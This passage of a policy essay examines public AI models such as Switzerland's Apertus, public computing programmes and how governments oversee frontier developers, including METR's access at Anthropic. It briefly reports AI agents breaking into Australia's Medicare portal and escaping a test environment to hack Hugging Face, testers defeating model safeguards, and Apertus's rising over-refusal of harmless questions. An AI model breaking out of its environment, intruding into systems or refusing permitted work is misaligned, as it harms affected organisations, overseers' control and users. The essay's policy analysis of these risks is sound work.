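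Agent protocols add the most connections. They also make switching easier, since a business that changes assistants can keep its connectors, but a malicious connector can reach the users of every assistant that accepts it. These protocols spread without a mandate, so governments would do more good by requiring identity checks and a way to expel bad participants than by requiring companies to connect.

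An access duty adds the most risk. It also does the least to help customers switch suppliers, because ordinary customers can already buy from several. It would most help customers whom a supplier has cut off without warning. A narrower rule could protect them by requiring companies to give existing customers notice and reasons before withdrawing a service, with an exception for urgent misuse. European competition law already treats withdrawal more strictly than an initial refusal. The narrower rule would have left Anthropic free to decide who first received Mythos Preview.

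## Public AI models and public computing so far

A government that dislikes the terms on which companies offer AI can also supply some itself. Several governments have started to do so, but they spend most of the money on computing power for others to use, and few public bodies have trained a general-purpose language model. Anyone can test the existing public models and compare their performance with that of private ones.

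### Switzerland's Apertus

The best-documented public model is Apertus. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on Alps, a public supercomputer, and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers kept training the original models on new material, which let the models accept images and sound, reason before answering and read longer documents.

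The project had 9 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), and the main training runs used about 2 million of them. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole allocation would have cost $18 million, which is little for developing a language model of this size.

Tan and colleagues argue that publishing a model does little for people who lack the computers to run it. Public AI, a non-profit organisation, therefore runs Apertus on a website and lets programmers connect their software to it. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the organisation as the model's official international deployer. Public AI also hosts EuroLLM, which the EU funds, and ALIA, a Spanish public model. Its partners include public computing centres in Germany and Australia, but also Intel and Amazon's cloud business.

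Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads in the first year. The developers know of only about 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions, which are probably a better guide to real use than downloads. The canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with Apertus, and its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a newsroom in Basel uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Liip, a Zurich software agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but had not used it for clients, because too many statements in the model's answers were not supported by the documents it was given.

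### Public computing programmes

Larger sums go to computing centres and subsidies:

| Programme | Public money | Computing power | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | About €10 billion for these and for supercomputers, 2021–2027 | 19 centres attached to public supercomputers | Researchers, start-ups and small companies |
| EU AI Gigafactories | €10 billion planned, about €1 billion of EU money firm | At least 600,000 chips if all seven sites open | Companies, researchers and public bodies |
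| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Mostly existing federal machines and company donations | Depends on the donors | Several hundred research teams |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | About 38,000 chips in private data centres by late 2025 | Start-ups and researchers, for about $0.75 per chip-hour |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million | 5,448 chips | Researchers and government scientists |

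The American pilot began in January 2024. Nvidia pledged $30 million to it and Microsoft pledged $20 million, which were among the larger contributions. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a permanent version.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states. Its fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). In July 2026, EuroHPC JU invited bids for the AI Gigafactories, which are far larger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000. A site with 100,000 chips could supply Apertus 1.5's entire computing allocation in 90 hours.

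Most of the money is uncertain, however. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the plan expects €20 billion from private investors on top of the public €10 billion. Open Future counts only about €1 billion of the EU's share as firm, and the rest depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed. EuroHPC JU first set a deadline of 12 November for bids, but its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) later moved it to 4 February 2027 for one group of bids, so that national governments could finish approving their contributions. The sites should open within 18 months of selection, so probably not before the second half of 2028, whereas private companies were already running sites with 100,000 chips in 2024.

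It is also debatable whether the Gigafactories are public AI in the narrower sense, because companies will lead them and the public contribution is a promise to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes governments as an "anchor customer". India similarly pays part of the price that private data centres charge. In April 2025 it chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national language model and offered it about 4,000 chips for six months, or about 17.5 million chip-hours if used around the clock. That is almost twice what the Apertus 1.5 project had. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about crowded markets, such subsidies could make a race between private developers more dangerous.

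### The gap to the frontier

Xu and colleagues tested Apertus against other models that anyone can download. GPQA, one of their tests, consists of difficult science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. All the models in this comparison answered without reasoning first:

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion parameters) | EuroLLM (22 billion) | Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (27 billion) |
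|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 32.1% | 32.1% | 58.5% | 72.1% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0% | 43.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 89.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3% | 51.6% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8% | 66.3% | 74.2% | 77.8% | 74.3% |

Gemma 4 has less than half as many parameters as Apertus but does better on questions about Switzerland. Reasoning before answering did not help Apertus on the science questions, where it scored 30.1 percent. The best private models had passed 90 percent on a selected set of GPQA questions by the end of 2025, though they reason at length before answering. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. Goldstein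 and Salib estimated that cheap imitators would be six months behind.

One explanation for the gap is that the Apertus developers use only openly available data and respect website owners' objections. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says that such limits reduce performance. But they seem unlikely to account for most of the gap. OLMo 3.1, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open and has less than half as many parameters. When allowed to reason, it solved 79 percent of the problems in a 2025 American mathematics competition, compared with 22 percent for Apertus. Public funding isn't a sufficient explanation either, because K2 Think V2, from a university founded by Abu Dhabi's government, solved 75 percent. The Apertus developers also stopped training the larger model before it had gone through all the planned material.

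Apertus is much closer to its rivals in translation. Xu and colleagues compared translations of Swiss government texts in 12 language directions with an automatic quality metric. The smaller Apertus model scored within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 in every direction, with both scoring around 80, which makes Ticino's choice of Apertus understandable.

### Whether Apertus restrains private companies

For most tasks, people unhappy with ChatGPT's price have better alternatives than Apertus, including open-weight models such as Gemma that are free to download. So Apertus adds little to price competition. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's release statement that Apertus isn't meant to compete with private frontier models. In the economic models, a cautious public developer slows private ones only if it has a good chance of winning, which Apertus doesn't have.

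Apertus could have more influence on standards of conduct. Its developers list their training data and have removed material from older collections when website owners later objected. A regulator can point to Apertus when a company claims that such documentation is impossible. The company could reply that these practices make Apertus weak, but OLMo's results make that reply less convincing.

It also gives public bodies some bargaining power as customers. The canton of Ticino can refuse a commercial translation service's terms because it has a working replacement. It would negotiate for an AI programmer from a much weaker position, since it has no comparable public substitute.

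### A public model as a backup

A backup needs to be good enough, available when the first system fails, and unlikely to make the same mistakes. Apertus's main strength as a backup is its availability. Xu and colleagues report that a compressed version of the larger Apertus model needs 49 gigabytes of memory and runs on a single 96-gigabyte chip. A hospital could run it in its own building and continue translating and summarising during a cloud outage. Five outside providers also ran the model when the developers compared services in September 2026, with average response times between 2.1 and 4.3 seconds, so the service need not stop if one host fails.

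Whether the model is good enough depends on the work. The developers say they did not design version 1.5 for agents, and it can't combine reasoning with outside tools. A company whose agents place orders and edit software would have no adequate public replacement if its supplier went down.

The evidence on shared mistakes is mixed. The developers trained Apertus from scratch on their own selection of data, so it should differ more from private models than an adapted copy of Llama would. However, unlike version 1.0, version 1.5 sometimes identifies another company as its creator, particularly in less common languages. Xu and colleagues found no such statements in the later training data. They suspect that the model picked up traits indirectly from text written by other AI models, on the web or in published examples of reasoning. If a model can acquire a false identity this way, it might also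 acquire other models' errors, which would support Tieman and Markou's suspicion that training data has converged.

Apertus is also a poor choice for checking another model's facts. On a test of short factual questions, the larger version gave a false answer about 60 percent of the time, slightly more often than its predecessor. An office that compared Apertus's answers with those of a better model would spend most of its time investigating disagreements caused by Apertus's mistakes.

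### What the projects did for safety

The Apertus team did more safety work than its limited budget might suggest. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, so the team made versions of each release candidate with the refusals removed and tested how useful they were for causing harm. This is a better test for an open-weight model than checking whether it refuses. The tests covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, child sexual abuse and hacking, among other subjects, and outside evaluators also had access to the altered versions. A single likely and severe risk could block the release. The team withholds the detailed criteria because they could help an attacker, but offers its review report on request.

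Apertus's ordinary safeguards are less impressive. On a set of harmful requests that included attempts to trick the model, the larger Apertus complied 29 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for Llama 3.3 and only 1.6 percent for Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 model. Public ownership evidently doesn't guarantee stronger refusals. Apertus also became far more reluctant to answer harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. On a difficult set of these, its refusal rate rose from 2.9 percent near the start of the later stage of training to 67.6 percent at the end, though some of the questions do deserve a refusal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, more than its training to refuse.

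Openness has helped researchers find faults. The team publishes copies of the model from different stages of training, so outsiders can study when a problem appears. Researchers have used the smaller model's internal workings to detect when it is about to get stuck repeating itself. Fifteen organisations tested version 1.5 a month before its release. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that after asking an outside tool for information, the larger model could keep writing and invent the tool's reply. The developers corrected the faulty setting that caused this.

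The public summary of Apertus's training data got worse with version 1.5. Under EU rules, developers must publish such a summary, and AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades them. Apertus 1.0 received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, the highest marks AIAL had awarded at the time. Version 1.5 received a C and a C+. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) explains that the newer summary mentions automated collection of web pages but not how it was done. The developers do publish a separate list of every dataset, so the lower grades reflect a poor summary more than secrecy. But the drop within a year suggests that public developers' transparency also needs outside checks.

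The computing programmes seem to have done much less for safety. India's plan assigned 45.6 billion rupees to computing power and about 0.2 billion, or 0.2 percent of the total budget, to "safe and trusted AI". In Europe, the published requirements for a Gigafactory cover its chips, power supply, and energy and water efficiency. EuroHPC JU's summary of them includes no safety test for the models that customers train there. A government that pays for the computing power could require such a test from its users, which would be simpler than regulating a company that uses its own machines. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute can use public machines for its research.

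### Open release without recall

Because Apertus is an open-weight model, the team can't recall a dangerous version and has instead added some weak controls. People who download the model must give a name and email address and accept a usage policy. This lets the team notify them of updates, but someone intending harm can give false details or get a copy elsewhere. The model's output is not filtered. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the notes that accompany the smaller model, advises users to download a new version every six months, partly so that the developers can act on requests to delete personal data. Users don't have to follow this advice, and the makers of more than a hundred adapted versions would each have to update their own.

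The benefits of openness seem to outweigh this risk for the current version of Apertus. A criminal who wanted to run a capable model privately would choose Gemma or Qwen, which anyone can already download. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the larger Apertus scored 56.7 percent, about the same as Llama 3.3 at 57.1 percent. Withdrawing Apertus would barely hinder an attacker, and Ticino and the researchers would lose a useful model.

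This argument depends on Apertus being behind the frontier. A public model that put pressure on private companies by matching their best products might also be the first model that capable that anyone could download. So open release is safest when the public model does least to restrain private developers. A government with a frontier model could run it only on its own computers at first, give researchers supervised access to its internal workings, and publish the parameters once comparable models were widely available. Delaying the release would make the model somewhat less transparent, but the government could still withdraw it before then if it found a serious fault.

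### Chips, money and political control

The most common objection to public AI is that it relies on the same suppliers as private AI. Alps and Isambard-AI both use Nvidia chips, and Stan points out that the Gigafactories' chips will also come from America. Owning the chips still gives some protection, because a computing centre can keep using its machines until they wear out even if its supplier stops selling to it, whereas a customer cut off by a cloud company loses service that day. The protection is weaker where public models run on private clouds. An Amazon outage could affect part of Public AI's service as well as the companies it is meant to be an alternative to.

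Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business and previously worked on government supercomputers, makes more technical objections in *A critique of the call for public AI*. The critique responds to a 2024 Vanderbilt University report that called for the American government to build its own AI supply chain, from chips to applications. Lockwood considers staff the biggest obstacle, because the best people would need to be paid more than the president and many would dislike working in a slow organisation that rarely removes poor performers. Lockwood also thinks it would be too expensive to be practical for the government to train models in parallel with the largest companies so that officials can inspect them. In Lockwood's view, the government would learn more by cooperating with the companies, as American science agencies have long done with the contractors that run their laboratories.

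Apertus partly answers Lockwood's objection. More than a hundred people, most of them at universities, built a working model with 70 billion parameters without the salaries that frontier companies pay. But Apertus is not a frontier model, and the objection is strongest for frontier models. A government that only wants a translator or a model for researchers to study doesn't need to outbid the leading companies for staff.

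Lockwood also doubts that public supercomputers are reliable enough, and challenges a government laboratory to finish training a model with a trillion parameters. The larger Apertus model has about a fourteenth as many. Scheduling and failures split its three main training stages into 101 segments. Restarts, saving and stalls made training about 30 percent slower overall than its measured speed while running. For about two weeks, training ran only at night and on weekends because another project needed all of Alps. A university project can tolerate such delays, but they would hurt a developer trying to keep up with private companies.

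Budget disputes are a further risk. Lockwood asks what happens to a public AI centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. The American government shutdown of 2025 lasted 43 days. A centre with 100,000 chips standing idle throughout would have lost about $206 million worth of computing, at $2 per chip-hour. Ordinary politics can also disrupt public computing. In August 2024 a new British government cancelled £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, then in June 2025 promised £750 million to build one there. A fund that parliament approves for several years at a time would reduce this risk, and the use of contractors already protects some American laboratories.

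Political control could also affect what a model tells people. Lockwood reasonably rejects the idea that a public system would be free of the whims of powerful people. The Apertus team responds to this risk by publishing its training method and a charter of the principles it trains the models to follow. Users can see if the principles change, and an organisation that disagrees with them can retrain the model. Private models face political pressure too. An American executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its definition of ideological neutrality. Still, a government has more direct control over a model that its own agency runs, so leaving development to universities, as Switzerland does, seems safer.

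### One public model or several

Tan and colleagues' objection that Europe spreads its public computing too thinly seems fair, since Apertus and EuroLLM got the same low score on GPQA. If five countries each spent 9 million chip-hours, a joint project would have 45 million. Models don't improve in proportion to the computing used, but a joint project could run better experiments and bring the best staff together. An article on Public AI's site proposes an "Airbus for AI", a frontier laboratory that would combine national laboratories and companies, named after the European aircraft maker.

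The EU is already trying to coordinate its AI Factories. ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a programme of about €25 million to do this. That is less than a thousandth of the planned investment in the Gigafactories, though coordination costs much less than chips.

Several models would add some redundancy only if each were good enough to replace another. Two or three joint projects using different data and different computing centres would be a reasonable compromise. This would also avoid adding a dozen more developers to a race if any of them approached the frontier.

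### Paying to keep a model running

A model still needs money after its release. A service that kept 230 chips busy all year would use as much computing as the main training runs for Apertus 1.5. Staff also have to fix faults and make the model work with new software. When version 1.5 came out, the common programs for running language models did not yet support it, so users needed a modified version. One made by a company that volunteered handled batches of images wrongly until the Apertus team noticed. If a budget covers only building the model, this work is left to whoever chooses to do it.

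In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run language models on their own computers. Individual volunteers made about 65 percent of the changes in the project's first months but only about 30 percent by 2026. The core team and employees of chip companies and other businesses made most of the rest. In February 2026 the founders joined Hugging Face, the company that also hosts the files of most open models, including Apertus. Lee and colleagues find that companies contribute support for their own chips, so a program that began as a way to avoid dependence on large companies has come to rely on them.

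They call for sustained public funding of such software. Tan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at the cost of hosting. The case is good because the sums are modest and every open model benefits, including those that no government trained. Public funding would also make it easier to fix security flaws quickly. But a government that pays for this shared software also makes dangerous open models easier to run, and can't limit the benefit to its own models.

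### A state share in a private company

In 2026 American politicians also discussed public ownership of AI companies. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that US officials were interested in a stake in the industry, and Senator Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. There is a recent precedent in chipmaking, where the American government took about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025 and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

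A share in a company and a public model have different effects on safety:

| | Building a public model | Owning a share of a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | One more | Unchanged |
| Backup if a private supplier fails | Yes, if the model is good enough | None |
| What researchers can inspect | Whatever the public body opens to them | Nothing extra, unless the terms require it |
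| The state's gain from a faster release | Mostly prestige | A higher share price and larger dividends |

The last difference could weaken regulation. Suppose a government owns half of a company worth $500 billion, and the government's regulator delays one of the company's models for testing, which lowers the company's value by 4 percent. The government's stake loses $10 billion in value, roughly the entire public contribution planned for Europe's Gigafactories. Officials who count on that money for pensions or tax cuts would have a strong reason to shorten the tests. A public laboratory that delays its own model loses far less because it has few sales.

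Owning equal shares in all the leading companies would give a government a better incentive in one respect. It would gain nothing overall when one company took customers from another, so it would have less reason than either company to want a race. In Gan's model, most of the pressure to race comes from this contest for customers. A government with half the votes in every large developer could try to make them all slow down together, but it would not control foreign rivals. Under terms like Intel's, which mostly commit the government to vote with the board, it would share in the profits from racing without being able to stop the race.

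## Whether public capacity and fewer firms make oversight easier

Supporters of public AI expect a government that builds models to be better at inspecting private ones, while critics expect it to be lenient with its own. Some safety researchers prefer having few developers because they are easier to monitor. Britain and the United States have both run testing institutes for several years, and in 2026 Anthropic opened its internal records to an outside evaluator. Nuclear power offers a longer record of a government both promoting and regulating an industry.

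### Two testing institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce whose aims included building British foundation models. The taskforce soon concentrated on safety instead. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American AI Safety Institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

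| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Early funding | £100 million (about $125 million) | $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A much smaller team |
| Computing power | Priority use of public supercomputers | Help from the Energy Department's laboratories through a joint task force |
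| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 |
| Published findings | Reports on single models, free testing software and a review covering more than 30 models | Joint reports with Britain in 2024, then evaluations of Chinese models |

The British money had to last more than a year, so the gap in annual budgets was smaller than these figures suggest. In December 2025 the British institute reported that its staff had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had attacked. This took them more than seven hours for one newer model, compared with ten minutes for an earlier one. The institute did this work on other developers' models, and neither it nor CAISI has a general-purpose model of its own.

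In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so CAISI could test them without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model.

Britain's institute, the stronger of the two, seems to owe its capacity to money, skilled testers, computing power and access, though two institutes are too few to prove much. Public computing helped, but a public model played no part.

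In *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), Esposito and Zhang explain why skilled testers are hard to replace. A question distinguishes two models only if it is near the limit of what they can answer. As models improve, the easy questions no longer distinguish them, and few people can write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang also argue that private test makers spend too little, because governments and customers benefit from a good test without paying for it. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars on a test produces total benefits worth 20√x million dollars. Spending $100 million would maximise the net benefit, but a company that captures a quarter of the benefits would spend only $6.25 million. Some of the evidence for the scarcity of expert testers comes from micro1, a platform that supplies them and so profits from the demand. The argument still favours spending public money on tests and testers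 rather than on one more model.

Vincent and colleagues are partly right that inspectors need practical experience of building AI. Britain hired people who had gained it at private companies. A modest public project such as Apertus could train more of them cheaply, but they would learn little about agents or the largest training runs, and nothing about what private companies keep in their files.

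### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, saw some of those files. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access". METR worked with AI companies on three quite different sets of terms during 2026, which it set out in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), and in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives further details of the last one.

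| Assessment | What METR could use | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Information from all four companies | Some redactions, none important to METR's conclusions except where it noted them |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Ten business days with the model, its scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
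| The speed of Anthropic's research, 12 August to 29 October | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could remove any information that was not public |

The last assessment asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

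An evaluator that sees more of a company's secrets has to leave more out of what it publishes. The February assessment of four companies lost little to redaction, but the far deeper assessment of one company lost most of its best evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and its record gives them some reason to. In May 2026 METR said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

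That review shows what access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version acknowledged that a doubling was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

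Members of the British Parliament have had less success. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking about the redactions. On 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private.

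Byrne's argument seems right. Bank supervisors and tax inspectors routinely read commercial secrets and face legal penalties for leaking them. METR saw the evidence because Anthropic chose to show it, and Anthropic could choose not to next year.

### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

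OpenAI is one of the largest and most closely watched AI companies in the world, so the delay was not caused by the difficulty of tracking many small developers. A reporting duty would have shortened the delay only if OpenAI knew about the breach before September. If it didn't, a rule requiring it to keep and review records of what its agents did would have been more useful. A rule modelled on telephone outage reports would probably not have covered the breach, because a break-in like this one need not interrupt service.

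Who receives an incident report also matters. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the report goes to an emergency office in California. If an agent enters a government's portal, that government needs to hear about it directly so it can find out what the agent read and close the security gap.

In July several OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The chair of the House of Commons science committee then asked the British AI minister, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists mandatory reporting among the questions for the companies. The reports would cover deceptive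 behaviour and evidence that human control is failing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord says frontier companies should have:

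1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
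4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". It also doesn't limit how fast companies can go, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. The reports it calls for go to a company's own board, so a company could follow all four layers without informing the Australian government.

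The layers also depend on executives acting on what they hear. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, so the fourth layer would be worth having if companies staffed it well. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

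The American government has separately arranged to review frontier models before release. The review came out of an executive order of 2 June, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes as a turn towards caution after the administration spent its first year removing rules. The review is also voluntary, and its terms are secret. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that officials met the leading companies on 4 August with no plan to publish the details. A coalition of advocacy groups then asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how thorough the review is, or whether every company gets the same treatment.

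### Whether fewer companies would be easier to watch

METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. At that rate, permanent coverage of six companies would take 15 people, and coverage of twenty would take 50, or about half the technical staff that the British institute had in 2025. A full inspection would need several times as many people, because these figures cover only one subject. But the cost is small compared with what the companies spend, so the number of developers doesn't by itself make oversight unaffordable.

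The number of companies matters more if the inspection staff can't grow. Suppose each inspector who spends a year at a company has a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden problem there. Fifteen inspectors divided evenly among three companies would have a 41 percent chance of finding the problem at each one. Divided among fifteen companies, they would have a 10 percent chance at each, and it would take 75 inspectors to reach 41 percent again. If Esposito and Zhang are right about how few people can test frontier models, a government may not be able to hire that many at any price.

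A regulator also has to know that a developer exists, and finding one unknown company is harder than inspecting twenty known ones. Concentration among chip and cloud suppliers makes developers easier to find, however many there are, because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips and few companies can rent them out. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and told officials to draft a rule making cloud companies report such runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

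When there are several developers, inspectors can compare their models and find discrepancies that they could not see with only one. METR found a speed-up of 1.9 times when it measured Anthropic's progress using only Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the earlier Anthropic figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

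Competition gives companies a reason to keep secrets, though, and Anthropic gave that reason to the Commons committee. A monopolist would have no rivals to protect its research from, but it would also have less need to please anybody. METR's access, the October announcement and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down all helped Anthropic look more careful than its competitors, and a company without competitors would gain little from that.

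Large companies also have more influence on the rules than small developers do. A draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but the signed version gave it 30. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a consultant says Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry pushback, including from Sacks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

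Fewer companies would probably lobby harder because, as economists have long argued, each would gain more from the result. If delaying a rule is worth $900 million to an industry of three equal companies, each gains $300 million and will pay its own lobbyists. With ninety equal companies, each gains $10 million and would rather let the others pay. Trade associations partly solve this problem. On the other hand, six executives could sit at one table with the president and agree to meet regularly on safety standards, which would be much harder with ninety. So a concentrated industry finds it easier both to agree on precautions and to resist stronger ones.

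Companies can also gain influence by hiring. The science committee objected in its letter that Matt Clifford, who chairs the British public research funder ARIA, had taken what it called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both posts. The committee's chair saw a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. Rules on outside jobs could deal with this regardless of the number of AI companies.

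Vipra and Korinek would regulate the most concentrated part of the industry somewhat like a public utility, with disclosure duties and quality standards. This is sensible if concentration will happen anyway. It is a weaker argument for encouraging concentration, because a dominant company would have the most money to fight those duties.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the American nuclear weapons programme. A 1954 law let private companies build nuclear power stations, and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and protecting the public from it. The AEC also owned the laboratories that did much of the reactor research.

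Those laboratories gave the AEC knowledge that few outsiders had. In 1965, researchers at one of them, Brookhaven, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill about 45,000 people. The AEC did not release the study until 1973. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water failed to reach the model reactor's core. The AEC issued interim rules on cooling systems, and scientists from its own laboratories testified to their doubts about the rules at public hearings that began in 1972. The AEC then tightened the rules somewhat.

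The AEC's history therefore supports arguments both for and against public AI. The government learned where the dangers were by doing the research, but its officials wanted the industry to succeed, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about those dangers. Moving the regulatory staff into a separate division in 1961 was not enough to prevent this, because the same commissioners still ran both sides of the agency, as the same leadership does at Brazil's central bank.

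The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while another agency took over reactor development and weapons. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress also gave the NRC a research office so that it would not have to depend on promoters of nuclear power for information.

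The split changed whom the regulators answered to, but it didn't immediately change their habits, since most of them had come from the AEC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Today the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power station, and they are legally entitled to go where they need to. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether the split itself made reactors safer.

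The government's own nuclear weapons plants stayed outside the new arrangement. The Department of Energy both owned them and supervised their safety, and severe contamination at sites such as Hanford and Rocky Flats became a national scandal in the 1980s. Congress created an independent safety board for the plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. A public AI model would be in much the same position if a ministry both ran it and judged its safety. The simplest remedy is to put it under the regulator that inspects private models, with the same tests and reporting duties.

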